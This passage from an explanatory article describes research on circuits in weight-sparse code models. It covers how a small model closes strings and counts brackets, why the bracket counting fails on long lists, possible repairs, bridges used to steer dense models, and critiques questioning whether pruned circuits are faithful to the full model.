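The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to follow a variable with `.add` if the variable holds a set and with `+=` if it holds a string. In others, it chooses between `enumerate` and `range`, or between opening a file for reading and opening it for writing.

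A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A *node* is one neuron, one channel (a single number) inside an attention head, or one place where a component reads or writes a number in the residual stream. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers

1. give every node a switch;
2. replace the activation of each switched-off node with its average over the training data, so that it no longer carries information about the prompt;
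3. train the switches, with the weights left as they are, to minimize task loss + c × number of nodes switched on, where c sets the price of a node;
4. keep the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15.

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the right token, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent.

The circuits in a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with equal loss on ordinary Python code. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance on a task collapsed when the researchers switched off only its circuit.

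### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the text so far is `print("hello`. The opening bracket and quote form one token, `("`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`.

1. The token `("` sets one number in the residual stream, and `('` would set a different one.
2. Two feed-forward neurons in the earliest layer read these numbers. One neuron is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
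3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the last position.
4. A positive result raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

With invented numbers, the third step looks like this:

| Token | Key (is it a quote?) | Query × key | Attention | Value (type) |
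|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | 5 | 0.987 | 1 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |

The head's output is 0.987 × 1, or about 0.99. With a single quote, the value would be −1 and the output would be about −0.99. The words inside the string make almost no difference, because their keys are zero.

Gao and colleagues also tested part of this account in the full model. On all kinds of Python code, holding the query constant raised the loss less than a fifth as much as removing it did. This supports the claim that the query hardly depends on the text.

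The central components of this circuit, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them to close strings. Anyone editing these components would therefore still have to check what the other 32 edges do.

### How a model counts brackets, and when it fails

In the bracket task, the model has to end a flat list with `]` and a list inside another list with `]]`. The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplest form and works in three steps:

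1. Each opening bracket sets a few numbers in the residual stream, which an attention head combines into a detector for opening brackets.
2. This head gives every token nearly equal attention, so its output is the average of the detector over the whole text. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth.
3. Another head uses the average as its query. It also has an *attention sink*, a constant that absorbs the attention when the scores are low. Only a high average overcomes the sink, and the head then raises the score of `]]`.

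An average is a poor way to count, because it falls as the text gets longer. A simplified calculation, with a detector value of 1 for each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.15, shows how the method can fail:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, right |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, right |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
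| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from the circuit and then produced them in the complete model. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list twice, and long nested lists made it close only once. The errors on long lists varied with the size of the depth signal, as they should if the explanation is correct.

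Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, possibly because they too count brackets by averaging. But small models could fail on long lists for other reasons. The researchers did not test large code models.

This is much closer to ordinary debugging than the methods in earlier sections. The researchers read the mechanism, inferred an input on which it should fail, and confirmed the failure. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by a member of the team, likens the difference to the one between using print statements and using a debugger.

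### What a repair would look like

The circuit also shows that lowering the threshold to catch long nested lists would not work, because it would cause errors on short flat ones. In the table, the short flat list has a higher average (0.10) than the long nested list (0.05), so no fixed threshold can handle both correctly.

A repair has to correct for length. One possibility is to give the averaging head a second input, a marker that is 1 on the first token and 0 everywhere else. Its average over n tokens is 1/n. Subtracting 1.5 times this average from the bracket average gives

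(number of opening brackets − 1.5) / n

The result is negative for one bracket and positive for two at any length, so the model could use a threshold of zero. The difference still shrinks as n grows, so the next head would have to amplify it. This change would require adding one connection and adjusting the weights of a few others. It would not help with the stray bracket in a comment, because the model would also need a way to tell comments from code.

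Gao and colleagues don't report trying a repair, and nobody else seems to have published one for this circuit. The closest result comes from Rai and colleagues, who made dense models close the right number of brackets by amplifying their most reliable attention heads. On HumanEval, a test of general programming, amplifying 20 heads hardly changed the scores of two of the three models tested and raised Llama 2's from 11.6 to 17.1 percent. But the bracket prompts were all short and followed one template, so the repair doesn't address long lists.

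Their results also suggest that a circuit may not be the best guide to a repair. When they chose the heads by a standard circuit analysis instead, amplification worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters but failed on the hardest prompts in three of the four GPT-2 models.

### The price of a readable model

Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had picked circuits that looked simple. Part of the work was removing nodes that pruning had left in by mistake. For the bracket circuit, they also merged parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The simplified version leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

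Finding a circuit also requires someone to think of a task first. The researchers are optimistic that they could have found the string circuit without any task examples by following its edges, but they think this is unlikely for the bracket circuit, whose six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. According to the essay, randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. Developers therefore can't yet look through a sparse model for unknown bugs.

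Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics cards multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix units but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow this gap, but the researchers do not expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

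For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable. However, the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem. Even the small code models in the editing experiments have billions of parameters.

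### Bridges to existing models

Few developers would replace a working code model with a far weaker one just because it is easier to read. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, small networks that translate activations between the two models. There is one before each attention part and each feed-forward part. Besides predicting Python code, the training has two goals:

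- A bridge should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's at the same point, and the reverse.
- If a run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, the output should match that of the dense model.

The researchers can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and translate a change to it into a change to the dense model:

change to dense activation = strength × (wanted value − current value) × the channel's direction in the bridge

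In one test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. The researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single quote and passed the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In another test, they changed a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as `while True:`. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True` instead of starting a new line, though the effect was weaker.

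This is a form of steering in which the direction comes from a circuit. The usual method, taking the average difference in activations between paired examples, could probably produce a direction for quote type with much less work. A bridge would be worth the extra work if its directions had fewer side effects, but these two preliminary tests on a four-layer model are not enough to show whether they do.

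A newer method needs no second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W of an existing model as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can switch units on and off as they do with nodes. The method reproduced the original model as accurately as transcoders did, with less than 1 percent of the data, and its circuits needed fewer edges. It worked on one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model, but the researchers replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices only in GPT-2 Small. Even with fewer edges, a person may still not understand what each unit does.

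### Interpretable but possibly unfaithful

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four further tests suggested that pruning can create a mechanism instead of uncovering one.

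The normal task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" after a male name. Drori replaced these answers with nonsensical ones, "when" for female names and "is" for male names. Pruning still found a circuit that gave the nonsensical answers with a probability above 95 percent. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the normal task.

In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The head still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.

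Some nodes behaved differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

**Different behaviour on new prompts.** In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but this shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun 81 percent of the time in that case, so it was not relying on the shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits relied on it and almost always gave the wrong pronoun. Repeating the pruning with a different random seed could produce a circuit with the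 opposite behaviour.

Pruning can do this because it searches through a vast number of subsets of nodes and keeps whichever gives the right output. A commenter on the post points out that the search can also remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out. The suggested remedy is to let an adversary switch any of the discarded nodes back on. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever nodes the adversary chooses.

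The objection has limits. Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful circuits. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. None of the tasks involved code, and Drori faults the pruning method, not sparse training itself.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not pass the strictest test, *causal scrubbing*. This test replaces a node's value with its value on another prompt that the explanation treats as equivalent, replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values on random prompts, and checks whether the output stays the same. A similar doubt applies to attribution graphs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model, one kind of transcoder turned a multi-step computation into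 a sum of single steps.

The bracket circuit is better supported than Drori's examples because it correctly predicted the full model's behavior on unusual prompts, a kind of test that Drori's pronoun circuits failed. For a developer, testing such predictions is the most useful check, and it requires only the original model and some new prompts.

### Single weights and known neurons

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started with a single weight rather than a task and asked when that weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe where those changes occurred. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model mattered when the current token was `import` or `from`.

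They scored each description by restoring the weight only where the function returned true, and then only where it returned false:

score = min(share of the effect regained where true, 1 − share regained where false)

If restoring the weight where the function is true regains 90 percent of the effect, and restoring it elsewhere regains 20 percent, the score is min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its score reliably reached 0.75 on new text and the function was true for at most half of all tokens.

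| Model | Interpretable nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the code model still have no reliable short description. Some may need a longer one. A weight in the string circuit scored −0.98 when the function had access to only the current token, because a quote looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function also had access to the previous eight tokens. These descriptions would help someone choose a weight to edit, since they indicate which other text the edit might affect, but they don't explain what the weight contributes in that text.

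Models with readable parts can also be used to test other interpretability methods. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer may be active at a time. The model limits activations rather than weights, but its neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of a dense model. Because the researchers know which neurons produced each output, they can check whether a method finds them. A transcoder's learned vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest real neuron vectors, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder's. This favours transcoders for studying feed-forward layers, though even their features matched the real neurons only partly.

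For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep the probability of the model's next token at 95 percent or more of its original value. The median was 12 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues found these circuits one prompt at a time by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's objection may apply here too.

### From one token to a whole function

Each of OpenAI's circuits explains a choice between two tokens. The line `U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(A, full_matrices=False)` has about 20 tokens, and an ordinary code model chooses each one from its whole vocabulary. A complete `svd_basis` has several such lines, which also have to be consistent with each other.

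Circuits with a loss of 0.15 per token would have a probability of e^(−0.15 × 20), or about 5 percent, of getting 20 choices in a row right. Gao and colleagues could make circuits as accurate as they wanted, but only by adding edges. Different tokens would probably share some circuits, so explaining a function might take less than one researcher-day per token. But someone would also have to explain how the circuits interact, and no one has done this for even a short function.

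The circuit most relevant to confusing V with Vᴴ tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. When the program assigns `current = set()`, an attention head copies the variable's name to the token `set()`. When `current` appears again, another head uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the new position. The circuit uses seven attention channels, and the researchers offer only a partial explanation of it. To handle `Vh`, a model would also have to store the fact that the axes are in the rows and detect when a later line reads them from the columns.

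The choice between `svd` and `linalg` after `torch.` is a choice between two tokens, so it would fit the format of the 20 tasks. A sparse model would first have to learn both calls, and a model this small might not represent such a rare choice clearly. Another option, suggested in the essay, is to build bridges to an existing model for only a narrow set of prompts. A developer could use prompts that stop just before a PyTorch call, look for the circuit that favours `svd`, and test the circuit's predictions on the original model by renaming `V` or changing the code around it.
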